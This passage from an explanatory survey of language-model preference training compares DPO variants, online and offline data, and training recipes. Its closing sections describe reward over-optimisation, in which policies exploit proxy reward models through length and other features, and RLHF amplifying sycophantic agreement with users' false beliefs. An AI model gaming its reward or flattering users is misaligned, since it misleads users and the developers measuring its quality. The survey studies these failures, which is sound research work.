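KTO compares each answer with a reference point z₀ instead of a second answer. In theory, z₀ is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Sampling answers to estimate this would be slow, so KTO pairs each prompt in a batch with another prompt's answer, averages s over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. A change that raised s for all answers to a prompt would also raise z₀, so the policy has to learn what distinguishes the good ones.

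Unlike DPO, KTO's loss depends on how each answer's log-probability changes separately. With β = 0.1, z₀ = 0 and both λ weights equal to 1, the chosen answer's loss is 0.45 under Policy 1, where its log-probability rose by 2, and 0.57 under Policy 2, where it fell by 3. The rejected answer's loss is lower under Policy 2, but the total loss is still slightly lower under Policy 1, at 0.83 compared with 0.84. Ethayarajh and colleagues also warn that if the learning rate is too high, the implicit rewards of good and bad answers both decline.

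The λ weights compensate for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable answers. The researchers recommend setting them so that the desirable answers' total weight is between 1 and 1.5 times that of the undesirable ones. In one test they discarded 90% of the desirable answers, and KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full set of pairs. Both weights are 1 by default, so KTO does not use the best-known part of prospect theory, that losses hurt more than equal gains please. It keeps only the reference point and a curve that flattens at both ends.

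KTO's loss flattens at extreme implicit rewards, so KTO largely ignores answers that have them. If an answer labeled good has a very low implicit reward, the label may be wrong, and ignoring the answer helps. But the answer may instead be a good one that is hard for the model to learn, or one that only a minority of users like, and KTO largely ignores those too.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also show that when labels contradict each other, DPO's best policy can favour the answer that most people rejected. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, but the reference model makes B twice as probable as A. At β = 1, DPO multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.5, so B remains more probable. A KTO step moves the policy towards A. They present this as an advantage of KTO, but RLHF with the same β would also leave B more probable, because the penalty for departing from the reference model outweighs a modest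 majority. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 58, which makes A about 29 times as probable as B.

### ORPO: when there is no separate fine-tuning stage

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage and has no reference model. Raheja and Pochhi give its loss as the supervised loss on the chosen answer plus λ times a term that compares the two answers' odds. That second term is

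−log σ(log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected)), with odds = p / (1 − p),

where p is the geometric mean of the probabilities the policy gives to the answer's tokens. If p is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, their odds are 1 and 0.67 and the term is 0.51.

The supervised term counteracts displacement. If both values of p halved, the odds term would rise only slightly, to 0.56, but the supervised loss would rise by 0.69 per token. However, ORPO trains the model to imitate every chosen answer, even the bad ones. When Geng and colleagues used pairs of weak answers, imitating the chosen ones made the model worse, while DPO improved it. ORPO therefore suits datasets whose chosen answers are worth copying.

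### SimPO: length and the reference model

DPO adds up log-ratios over all of an answer's tokens. Raising each token's log-probability by 0.01 adds 0.5 nats to an answer of 50 tokens and 5 nats to one of 500, so length affects how easily the margin grows. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) uses the average log-probability per token instead and drops the reference model:

loss = −log σ((β/|chosen|) log π(chosen) − (β/|rejected|) log π(rejected) − γ),

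where |chosen| and |rejected| are the answers' lengths in tokens. The target margin γ requires the chosen answer to win by some distance. Suppose β = 2.5, γ = 1, and the average log-probabilities are −0.8 and −1.0. The chosen answer leads, but 2.5 × 0.2 − 1 is −0.5, so the loss is still 0.97, more than if γ were zero and the answers were level. The average gap has to reach 0.4 nats per token before σ gives 50%. Some papers write the margin as βγ, so γ needs converting before anyone copies a setting.

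Dropping the reference model saves memory but removes the only term that compares the policy with its starting point. How far a SimPO policy drifts depends on the learning rate, the margin and when training stops.

### Probability that leaks out of the pair

Any loss that depends only on the gap between two answers allows both to become less probable. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the cancellation of Z(x), which makes DPO convenient but leaves the overall level of the implicit rewards unconstrained. In the paper's example, a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the only label marks B as better than A. DPO can lower the probabilities of both A and B, which raises the probability of C even though nobody judged it.

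Their remedy is a penalty on any change in the pair's combined probability:

λ × (log((p(chosen) + p(rejected)) / (p_ref(chosen) + p_ref(rejected))))²,

where p is again the geometric mean over tokens. They add it to a length-normalised DPO and to SimPO. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they report relative gains of over 20% on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of chat answers, and over 9% on general benchmarks.

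The penalty is a sensible precaution, but it does not correct the theory, since the exact solution can change a pair's total probability. In the earlier three-answer example, the total for the two better answers rises from 0.50 to 0.82, as it should. The penalty works against such a rise when both answers in a pair are good, and it helps preserve their probability when both are bad.

Im and colleagues also explain how a model can improve while the chosen answers become less probable. After DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the token that fell most in an answer had typically dropped by about 10 nats. Much of the drop in an answer's probability therefore comes from a few tokens, while the rest of the answer remains about as likely as before.

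*ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme failure. They trained models to rank four answers about driving situations by average log-probability per token, using a loss much like SimPO's but without the margin γ and with a very small β of 0.12. Llama-2-7B learned to put the best answer first on 99.5% of new lists, but almost all the text it generated was the fragment "textt" repeated. Fourteen of the 17 base models they tried collapsed in a similar way, repeating one token or the forms of one word.

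The collapse was caused by a shift in the model's internal state that was nearly the same at every position in both chosen and rejected answers. In four collapsing runs, the shift lowered both answers' scores by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3. Because the loss depends on that gap, it barely changed, even as one token's score rose above all others. There is strong evidence that the shift causes the collapse. Adding it to an untrained copy of the model produced the same repetition, while random shifts of equal size did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect during generation reduced the share of degenerate answers from 100% to zero.

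The risk depends largely on how far each loss keeps widening the margin between the preferred and rejected responses. A logistic loss has almost no effect on a pair once the scaled margin reaches about 5. Li and colleagues calculated the gap per token needed to reach that margin, and trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback pairs with different losses.

| Loss | Gap per token at which pushing nearly stops | Degenerate answers, usual training | Degenerate answers, three times as long |
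|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, with a reference model | 42 nats | 99% | 99% |
| SimPO, small adapter trained | 2.4 nats | 0.7% | 28% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 2.4 nats | 0.7% | 80% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.3 nats | 3% | 1% |

DPO avoids this collapse because its loss sums over the whole answer. A margin of 5 at β = 0.1 requires 50 nats, which is only about 0.3 per token for an answer of average length. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent the collapse, so the reference model is not the reason DPO avoids it. Im and colleagues' penalty also failed to prevent the collapse when Li and colleagues tested it on the driving data with three times the usual training. One token still gained 78% of the probability that other tokens had lost.

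These runs started from base models without supervised fine-tuning, which is not how developers normally use SimPO. When Li and colleagues started from the SimPO paper's own fine-tuned model and used the recommended settings, the model did not collapse, even with three times the training. However, the longer training still reduced answer quality. A separate reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than the starting model's on 63% of prompts after the usual training, but on only 34% after three times as much.

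## Fresh samples or a fixed dataset, and how much the algorithm matters

Comparisons of PPO and DPO often mix up three separate choices. Training can be online, generating and scoring new answers as it goes, or offline, using a fixed dataset. The answers can be on-policy, generated by the model being trained, or off-policy, generated by earlier versions of it or by other models. The reward can be explicit, in a separate reward model, or implicit in the probabilities of the model being trained.

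PPO is normally online and on-policy, and uses an explicit reward model. DPO on a public dataset is offline and off-policy, and its reward model is implicit, so a comparison between the two varies all three choices at once. Developers can also combine these choices differently.

| Method | When the answers are generated | Who writes them | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Throughout training | The current policy | Explicit |
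| Online DPO | Throughout training | The current policy | Explicit for labelling, implicit in the loss |
| DPO on freshly sampled pairs | Once, before training | The starting model | Implicit in the loss |
| DPO on a public dataset | Before training | Other models | Implicit in the loss |

In online DPO, the policy generates several answers to a prompt, a reward model or other judge picks a better and a worse one, and the policy is updated with a DPO step on that pair. The updated policy then generates the next batch.

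Pan and colleagues note that sampling the pairs once, before training, avoids repeated calls to a judge during training and lets developers mix the new pairs with existing datasets. The pairs are on-policy when training starts but become less so as the policy changes.

Another hybrid, HyPO, applies the DPO loss to a fixed dataset and uses fresh answers only to estimate the KL penalty. Raheja and Pochhi describe it as a way to control drift online without new labels.

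### Why fresh answers might help

The usual argument for online training is that it improves coverage. A fixed dataset may contain few answers like those of the ideal policy. In online training, the policy's own answers become more like them as it improves, so each batch of comparisons is more informative than the last. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove this for a simplified kind of policy in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. To get within ε of the ideal policy, online DPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε), while any method limited to answers from the starting model can need a number proportional to 1/ε². Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 would take twice as many comparisons online and 100 times as many offline.

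The proof assumes that every new pair gets a label drawn from people's true preferences. In practice, a reward model trained on the original comparisons usually supplies the labels. The proof doesn't cover this case, in which online training adds new answers but no new human judgements.

Fresh answers also expose mistakes that the dataset doesn't cover, but this helps only if the reward model scores those answers correctly, even though it wasn't trained on them.

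Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, examine why online training usually does better than offline training in experiments. This is puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and sampling from the policy adds none. They prove that, under ideal conditions, the two methods reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards.

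They suggest that judging text is easier to learn than writing it. Checking a route through a maze only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but walking it requires knowing the right turn at every junction. If good summaries are also easier to recognise than to write, a reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that satisfies the rule, whereas offline DPO has to learn to write good summaries directly from the same data, which is harder.

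Offline training has mostly practical advantages. It is cheaper, and developers can inspect the whole dataset before training. In one experiment with a 0.5B model, described below, online reinforcement learning cost 46 times as much as offline training and was slightly less accurate than the best offline methods.

### Keeping the loss and changing the data

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training using the same loss, IPO. The experiments used four datasets of human comparisons, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and votes from Chatbot Arena. An 11B preference model relabelled every pair and later evaluated the results, so its preferences served as the ground truth. The offline policies, with 770 million parameters, trained directly on the relabelled pairs. The online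 policies trained on their own answers, labelled by a smaller preference model trained on the same pairs.

The online policies generally won more comparisons than the offline policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model, on all four datasets. Their best results were also higher, especially for summarisation and helpfulness. The researchers tried many settings for offline training but only one for online training, which makes the online advantage more convincing.

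They then tested whether coverage explained it. They saved every pair of answers from an online run with its prompt and label, shuffled the order of the data and trained a new policy on it offline. This policy did little better than the ordinary offline policies, except on the Chatbot Arena data. Mild shuffling did no harm, so the answers don't have to come from exactly the current policy, but the policy seems to need to train on them while it is still likely to write something similar.

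Better answers didn't solve the problem either. When Tang and colleagues built a dataset from answers generated by the final online policy, offline training on it improved the starting model only slightly. Datasets in which at least one answer per pair came from the starting model worked better. This qualifies Pan and colleagues' advice to look for the best possible chosen answers, because an excellent answer may teach a model little if it is too different from what the model would write.

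Coverage matters more in some settings. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised training on the winning answer, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. With IPO, the disadvantage of shuffled data also shrank as policies grew to 11B parameters, on two of the three tasks tested, while the ordinary offline policies caught up more slowly. These were older T5 models, so the size of the gap may be different for current models.

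Swamy and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the Reddit summaries, using DPO for both online and offline training. Both started from the same Pythia model, used the same human comparisons and took the same number of steps. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became the training pair. When GPT-4o judged the results, the online policies' win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whether training used all the human comparisons or only a small fraction.

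They also tested several explanations:

- More samples might simply make the optimisation easier. But adding prompts until online training had nearly three times as much data barely changed the win rate.
- Offline training might control drift poorly. But earlier attempts to add an explicit KL penalty to DPO, as HyPO does, had not completely closed the gap.
- Reward models might benefit more from varied data. The researchers therefore used only pairs written by the supervised model and labelled by GPT-4o. An online round starting from that model now did no better than offline DPO, but a round starting from the DPO-trained policy still brought an improvement.

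The last result suggests that fresh answers help mainly once the policy has moved away from the original data.

The evidence that judging responses is easier than writing them is good but indirect. Separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, even when both used the same data and starting model. Reward models much smaller than the policy also picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size.

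Swamy and colleagues then looked for tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. On two-word summaries, online training added only about 1 percentage point. It added nothing when summaries were scored with ROUGE-L, because a judge would have to know the reference summary and could then copy it. Both results fit their explanation. But the coverage argument would also predict a smaller gap for two-word summaries, because there are far fewer of them than full-length ones and a fixed dataset covers them much better.

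### How fresh the answers need to be

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied how often the model that writes the answers was updated to match the model being trained. Training started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For chat, the prompts came from real ChatGPT users, and an 8B reward model scored the answers. For maths, a program checked the final answers. The table gives scores on two chat benchmarks, judged by GPT-4, and one maths test.

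| Training | Answer-writing model updated | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3 | 32.0 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.2 | 39.4 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | Every step | 83.1 | 62.8 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | Every step | 75.2 | 59.1 | 58.1 |

The offline pairs came from the starting model, so they were on-policy at first. They still led to much worse chat results than regularly updated pairs, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' shuffling test. Updating the pairs every 10 steps was nearly as good as updating them every step, and on maths even every 100 steps was enough, with a score of 58.9. Less frequent updates save time because the program can generate many answers in parallel between them.

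Offline DPO also nearly doubled the AlpacaEval score, so it is a reasonable choice for a developer who lacks the resources for online training. The size of the further gain from online training is less certain, because models supplied both the reward and the final judgments. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a newsletter account of training with PPO, warns against trusting AlpacaEval blindly. The models it describes scored well on the length-controlled version but were still "extremely yappy".

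It is not always best to start preference training with a model's own answers. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO for one or two rounds. The off-policy answers came from UltraFeedback, and the same automatic judge labelled all the pairs. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Before training | One round, others' answers | One round, own answers | Others' answers, then own |
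|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 40.6 |
| Zephyr-7B, supervised only | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2, 2.7B | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 |

Llama, which had already been through extensive fine-tuning, learned more from its own answers. It reached its best score, 44.5, after two rounds of training on them. Zephyr did better with other models' answers at first, then gained a lot from its own. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model at an early stage needs variety and a more developed one needs high-quality pairs. Perhaps when a weak model writes both answers, neither is good, so it learns little from the choice between them. Phi-2's scores changed too little to tell us much.

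Other models' answers can also be a poor substitute for a model's own. *CroCo* (2026) trained the 9B model EuroLLM with DPO on its own answers and on answers from the 3B model aya. Training on its own answers improved results in 10 of 14 settings. With aya's answers, the largest gain was 1.7 points, and many results were flat or slightly negative. The paper attributes the difference to which model wrote the answers rather than to their quality. But aya is the smaller model, so quality could have contributed.

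Training on the model's own answers, with new ones sampled every few steps, seems the best default for a model that already follows instructions. A weaker model probably needs a round of training on good answers from other sources first. If people have to label every new pair, sampling this often is impractical, and a few large batches are more realistic.

### When the algorithm itself changes

The early comparisons of PPO and DPO changed the data as well as the algorithm. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examines why PPO did poorly on academic benchmarks and identifies three details that improve it: rescaling the advantages, using large batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy. Large batches helped most on writing code. In an account published in Interconnects the same year, switching to PPO on the same preference data added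 1.2 points to the overall score, and replacing the reward model with a 70B one raised scores on some benchmarks but not others. PPO's advantage in such comparisons may come as much from the fresh answers it samples as from how it updates the policy.

Lanchantin and colleagues' results support this. Once DPO also used fresh answers, it matched GRPO on maths and did slightly better on most of the chat measures. But GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge (54.3 to 50.4), so neither algorithm was clearly better.

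Online algorithms can still differ in how well they optimise the reward. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces DPPO, which changes the rule that limits how far one update can move the policy. In two experiments with a reward model trained on preferences, DPPO raised the reward faster than GRPO and to a higher final level. A higher score from the reward model does not necessarily mean that people prefer the outputs.

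*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of offline losses, with about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models. It used GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school maths problems. The models generated their own preference pairs from the 7,473 training problems, while supervised fine-tuning used the dataset's correct solutions. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

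| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| A version of GRPO | 58.0 | Not tested |

SimPO was the worst method on the small model and the best on the large one. Much of this reversal has to do with formatting, since answers count only if they appear in the required form. Under a looser rule, SimPO's score on the 7B model falls to 80.9 and supervised fine-tuning's rises to 80.3, which shrinks SimPO's lead from more than 9 points to 0.6.

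SimPO's weak result on the small model may also reflect its settings. With Li's values of β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the chosen answer's average log-probability has to exceed the rejected answer's by 5 nats per token to reach the target margin, compared with 0.4 in the earlier example.

Li also compared plain DPO with 19 alternatives on the 1.5B model, with five runs of each. None was significantly better, and only SimPO was significantly worse. The "20 variants" often cited from this comparison include plain DPO. These results don't show that the losses are equivalent, because five runs are too few to detect a moderate improvement at such a strict significance threshold (0.0026, to account for the number of comparisons), especially since DPO's own results had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. ORPO, for example, solved 4.1 percentage points more problems than DPO, but its p-value of 0.013 didn't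 meet the threshold.

The runs may not have been independent either. Li found a software bug that gave supposedly different runs the same data order, and for 12 of the 20 methods all five runs ended with identical training losses. Li fixed the bug and repeated the main comparisons for the 1.5B and 3B models, and the rankings held.

The study provides little evidence about learning from human preferences. Each GSM8K maths problem has one correct number, whereas several alternatives to DPO are meant for labels that are noisy, unpaired or implausibly unanimous. GSM8K is therefore a poor test of how well a loss handles conflicting votes. The differences between methods also hardly transferred to other tasks. On the 1.5B model, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, a harder set of problems.

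Developers should test methods at the model size they plan to use, repeat the runs, and check whether a gain comes from better answers or better formatting. Plain DPO is a sensible first choice because nothing has reliably beaten it here, but alternatives are still worth testing on noisy human labels because the evidence isn't strong enough to rule them out.

In Li's experiments with the 1.5B model, online training with GRPO took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning, for a gain of 3.6 points. The choice of online loss mattered far more than the choice of offline loss. A version of GRPO that works on whole answers instead of tokens scored 39.6%, and another version collapsed to 5.2%.

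### What current training recipes do

Published recipes usually combine several of these methods. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. GPT-4o labelled the preference pairs, which include answers from the model itself and from other models.

*Jais 2* (2026) describes Arabic-focused models with 8B and 70B parameters, which also go through supervised fine-tuning before preference training with DPO and GRPO. The supervised data cover 17 Arabic dialects and subjects such as poetry, religion, cuisine and dream interpretation. Some of these subjects may have no single correct answer, so the developers' choice of examples favours some views of a good answer before preference training begins.

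Developers can also train on preferences and checkable rewards at the same time. Lanchantin and colleagues put chat and maths prompts in the same batches, scoring the chat answers with the reward model and the maths answers with the checking program. This gave better average results across both kinds of task than training on either alone, and better chat scores than training only on chat.

A developer can even start from someone else's finished model. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters adapted the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B for legal, tax and journalistic work. The final training run cost less than $450,000. The team trained the model towards a "constitution", a set of written principles that the institution chose, and used language models as judges. For long research tasks, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate citations.

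In this recipe, the preferences are mainly an institution's. The team also released Snowdon, a version of the Qwen model retrained to follow different values. On the team's own tests, Snowdon scored 85.3 for political neutrality, up from the original's 51.5, but its robustness score fell from 66.7 to 42.2. The finished Thomson model scored 97.3 for neutrality and 60.3 for robustness. These neutrality tests can show that the model follows the chosen standard more closely, but not that people with different politics would all consider its answers neutral.

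## Over-optimisation, length bias and sycophancy

All these recipes train a policy to score well on a stand-in for human judgement, whether a reward model, an AI judge or DPO's implicit reward. Optimising the policy too far makes this score keep rising while quality as judged by people falls. This is called over-optimisation, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once it is a target.

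Overfitting is a different problem from over-optimisation. A reward model that overfits predicts its training labels well but new labels of the same kind poorly, and held-out comparisons reveal this. They don't reveal over-optimisation, because the held-out answers come from the same sources as the training answers. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards answers that neither set contains, and a reward model that is accurate on the held-out pairs can be wrong about these new answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the measure is performance on a finite sample.

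A reward model can also accurately predict labellers' choices when those choices are wrong. Suppose labellers tend to pick the longer of two summaries, though they would change many of these choices after rereading the post. An accurate reward model gives longer summaries higher scores, so the policy learns to write longer ones, and the labellers keep choosing them. Because the scores and the labellers' approval rise together, a test with the same labellers doesn't reveal the problem. Detecting it takes a different check, such as having someone read more slowly or comparing the summaries with the facts. More labels of the same kind would correct the reward model's errors in predicting the labellers' choices, but would also make it reproduce their bias more precisely.

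### The curve that rises and falls

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tested for over-optimisation directly. The team trained policies against an earlier version of its reward model with different values of β, and labellers compared the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model became anti-correlated with human preference. One of these over-optimised policies was about 250 nats from the supervised model, compared with 14 for the final policy. ROUGE, an older measure, was a worse target for optimisation. Under best-of-n sampling, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level with ROUGE than with the reward model.

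Tracing such a curve in detail takes more human votes than most teams can afford, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of human voters. This "gold" model, the 6B reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer always marked as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to measure the true result.

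Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gain in gold score followed

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling,

d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The constant a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b how strongly the proxy's errors count as the policy moves away. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is gone at twice that distance. With the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.25, it peaks at 1 point after 4 nats and returns to zero at 16. The curve for reinforcement learning falls more gently. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, it peaks at about 1.8 points after 20 nats and returns to zero only at about 148. This second formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

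The best-of-n formula was chosen using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt (about 6 nats), and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient *a* had the same value for proxies of every size, and only *b* fell as they grew. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of any size were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same data four times did not. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6B policy gained less than a 1.2B one because it started out better, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

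Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in quality. If the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, selecting answers with higher proxy scores still raises the true score, on average by half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

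The experiments also cast doubt on the KL penalty as a remedy. With a penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but not a higher gold score, so the effect was much like stopping the run earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. It is compatible with the poor human ratings of InstructGPT models trained without a penalty (β = 0), because a penalty can keep a run of fixed length from going past its peak true quality.

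KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

The gold model made these measurements affordable, but it greatly simplifies the real problem. Its labels contained no noise, and it had the same architecture as the proxies, so it may have shared some of their errors. The set-up also can't show what happens when people's labels differ from what they really want, as with the long summaries.

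### The same curve without a reward model

DPO over-optimises too, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes on the Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC's loss stops pushing a pair apart once the gap reaches a fixed margin. They tried seven values of β for each method and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

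For all three methods, win rates first rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. When β was small, the summaries were often best after only a quarter of the data, so over-optimisation doesn't require many passes over the same pairs. The 1B model deteriorated almost at once, while larger models held up better. IPO was the most resistant of the three methods and showed little or no decline with the 6.9B model. This result supports IPO's fixed target with evidence from real text, whereas earlier supporting experiments had used only toy policies.

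Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the results are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that the curve has a logarithmic term.

A developer can't find the peak by watching the usual training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate well. For IPO, accuracy was weakly related to the win rate, but the relationship disappeared among models of the same size.

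### How far a given number of labels can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

The reasoning starts from a simple selection problem. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, the best of n random answers is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. Always picking it costs about log n nats, so K nats can buy a gain of at most √(2K). The labels impose a limit of their own. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and they can't help anyone choose among answers they don't cover. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain is at most

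σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They also construct a dataset and a policy that come within a constant factor of this bound, even when the labels are noisy.

A developer should therefore let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, rather than look for one safe distance. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which roughly doubles the useful budget but raises the largest possible gain by only about 41%. A budget larger than the labels support adds no benefit and risks over-optimisation.

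To test the formula, the researchers used a 70B reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6B to 4B parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, which was not significantly different from √log M. On noise-free labels, however, √log M predicted significantly better for the two larger proxies. The evidence is therefore very good for steeply diminishing returns but weaker for the exact curve.

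The fits concern the height of the peak, while the budget rule comes from the theory. The theory also assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, whereas real reward models learn features that many answers share. The experiments reweighted or selected existing answers and trained no policy. PPO improves less per nat than best-of-n does, so the formula does not directly give a KL target for PPO. The researchers list human preferences and policy training as the next things to test.

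### How much of the improvement is length

Length is the best-documented feature that policies exploit. In the test with edited summaries, when an edit improved a summary and made it shorter, the 6.7B reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

The human figure was also lower for these edits than the 84.1% for edits in general. Perhaps improvements that shorten a summary are smaller on average, or the judges slightly preferred longer summaries. If the judges did have that preference, the reward model learned it from them and amplified it.

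The team estimated that length accounted for about a third of the 6.7B feedback model's advantage over the supervised model of the same size, so people were not simply choosing longer summaries. Extra length can also add detail that a reader wants. For example, a summary needs a few more words to mention the man's nerves as well as his first date.

Later work suggests that the share can be larger. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments by Singhal and colleagues in which answers grew longer during training, and optimising for length produced a large part of the gains that standard RLHF achieves. The survey also describes a length bias in reward models that score each step of reasoning. These models gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic was the same.

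Rafailov and colleagues tested a version of DPO that penalises length during training. It improved length-adjusted win rates, but at low KL divergence the 2.8B model trained with the penalty did worse than the one trained with standard DPO. The penalised model still over-optimised, possibly more severely. A policy can still exploit other features when it can no longer gain from length.

They also measured how well an answer's length predicted its implicit reward. Length was a much better predictor for the 1B model than for the larger ones, and a better predictor when the policy had stayed close to the reference model. They suggest that a model relies on the simplest feature available when it has little capacity or is held close to the reference model. If so, using a larger β to keep the policy close may protect against over-optimisation but make the policy depend more on length. Neither limiting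 the KL divergence nor correcting for length can therefore replace the other.

### How a small bias towards agreement grows

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Unlike extra length, it can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how preference training can increase sycophancy. The mechanism applies to any trait, including length.

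The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the β used here.) For a trait that each answer either has or lacks, the change in its frequency is therefore

Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z,

where g is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the others, Z is the average of e^(r/β), and both the covariance and the average are over the starting model's answers. The trait becomes more common exactly when the answers that have it score higher on average, after exponentiation.

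Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief in 30% of its answers. In the first case, every agreeing answer scores 0.2 higher than every correcting one, so under the Bradley–Terry model judges prefer agreement only 55% of the time. In the second case, every correcting answer scores 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and 10% score 3. The table shows how often the best policy agrees in each case.

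| β | Agreement always scores 0.2 higher | Agreement scores lower on average, with a few very high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 30.4% | 29.7% |
| 1 | 34% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 54% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 96% | over 99.9% |

In the first case, a slight majority among judges becomes near-certain agreement at β = 0.05. In the second, weak optimisation makes the policy slightly less sycophantic, but strong optimisation makes it much more sycophantic because exponentiation gives most of the weight to the few highest scores. A developer who tested only a lightly trained policy would miss this increase. Real training usually stops well short of the exact solution, so the table shows the direction of training rather than the expected result of a particular run.

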